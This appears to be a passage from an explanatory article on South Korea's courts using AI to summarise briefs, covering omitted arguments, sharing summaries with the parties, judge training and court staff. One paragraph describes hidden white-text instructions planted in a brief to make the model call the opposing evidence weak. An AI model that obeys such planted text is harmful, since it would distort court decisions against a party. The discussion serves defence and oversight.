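Most of these answers about responsibility change in the second phase, when the system is due to summarise complaints, answers and briefs. A judge can look up statutes and precedents in several places, but a party's argument exists only in the case file.

Suppose the tenant's 60-page brief mentions in one paragraph that the seller promised, after the sale, to repay the deposit personally, and the summary leaves this out. A judge who works from the summary will apply Judgment A correctly but dismiss the claim against the seller without considering the promise. The judge can guard against this only by reading the brief, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

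| | Finding law | Summarising briefs |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge has to check | The cited sources, and whether one is missing | The case file itself |
| Who is best placed to notice an omission | A lawyer or judge who knows the case law | The party who made the argument |
| Case for telling the parties | Weak, if the judgment cites its sources | Strong |
| Most likely ground of appeal | Wrong interpretation of the law | Failure to decide a point that a party raised |

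Under Article 451 of South Korea's Civil Procedure Act, a party may be able to have a case reopened if the final judgment fails to decide an important point that would have affected the result. If the system's summaries routinely left out minor defences, they could therefore create more work for the courts than they saved.

The parties could prevent much of this if they saw the summary, because each side knows what it wrote and would spot a missing defence in minutes. Courts could send the AI's list of issues to both sides before the hearing and ask for corrections. Some lawyers would try to reargue the case, so the court would need to limit replies to omissions and errors. This would still be a far better check than relying on one busy judge, and a more useful form of disclosure than a standard notice.

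The parties could also manipulate the software's summaries. A party could hide an instruction in a brief, for instance in white text on a white page, telling the language model to describe the other side's evidence as weak. The developers can strip out hidden text and test for such tricks, but it is harder to stop a lawyer from writing in whatever style the model tends to quote.

### Training judges

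The judiciary opened an AI Education Center at its training institute in Goyang, near Seoul, on 29 May 2026. Before that, judges could attend only occasional lectures and seminars. One seminar in 2025 drew about 300 judges, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Judiciary Establishes AI Education Center*. That is roughly a tenth of the country's judges. The institute worried that voluntary courses reached only judges already interested in the subject.

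The centre's courses cover how AI works, where it fails and how courts can use it. Its first big event, an "AI Literacy Super Week", was planned for 31 August to 4 September. It was to have three days of practical classes at beginner, intermediate and advanced level, then two days with the judges' AI research group on subjects such as AI's effect on law and the courts. The institute also planned to add AI lectures to the orientation for new judges from the end of 2026. It is considering a trial of such lectures in the courses judges take at set points in their careers, which could eventually become mandatory.

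The judiciary's AI committee, chaired by Justice Lee Sukyeon, adopted a proposal for continuous, systematic training at its seventh meeting, in December 2025. The committee argued that staff need to understand the principles and limits of AI for the courts to keep it under control and remain accountable for it.

Mandatory training makes sense because every judge can use the pilot, including those who would never sign up for a seminar. In the EU, the AI Act has required organisations that use AI to work on their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. But the doctors in Pakistan had also received training, and it went beyond a lecture or two. Judges would probably learn more from researching a question after being given a deliberately flawed answer, then seeing which errors they missed. This exercise would suit the centre's practical classes, and the results would give the courts data they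 lack on how often judges catch errors.

### The debate on court staff

The rule on checking answers also covers court staff. If a judicial researcher puts a wrong answer from the system in a memo, the researcher has broken the rule, but the judge who relies on the memo is still responsible for the judgment. The training institute is looking at ways to expand AI education for researchers, which matters because they may use the system more than the judges they work for.

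Staff have a more basic worry about their jobs. The Judicial Policy Research Institute, the courts' research body, and the association of judicial scriveners, who prepare court documents for clients, arranged a conference for 30 September 2026 on the future of court officials. The background was the new electronic litigation system, digital filing in criminal cases and the AI pilot. In its headline, 이데일리 summed up the proposal as reallocating staff instead of cutting them.

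The current pilot gives little reason to cut staff, because it does research and not the clerks' work. Automating transcription and address searches would affect clerks much more. Even then, reassigning them would fit the responsibility rule better than cutting them. If software takes over the typing, somebody still has to compare the transcript with the recording and make sure the papers went to the right person, and a judge with fewer staff would have less time to check anything.
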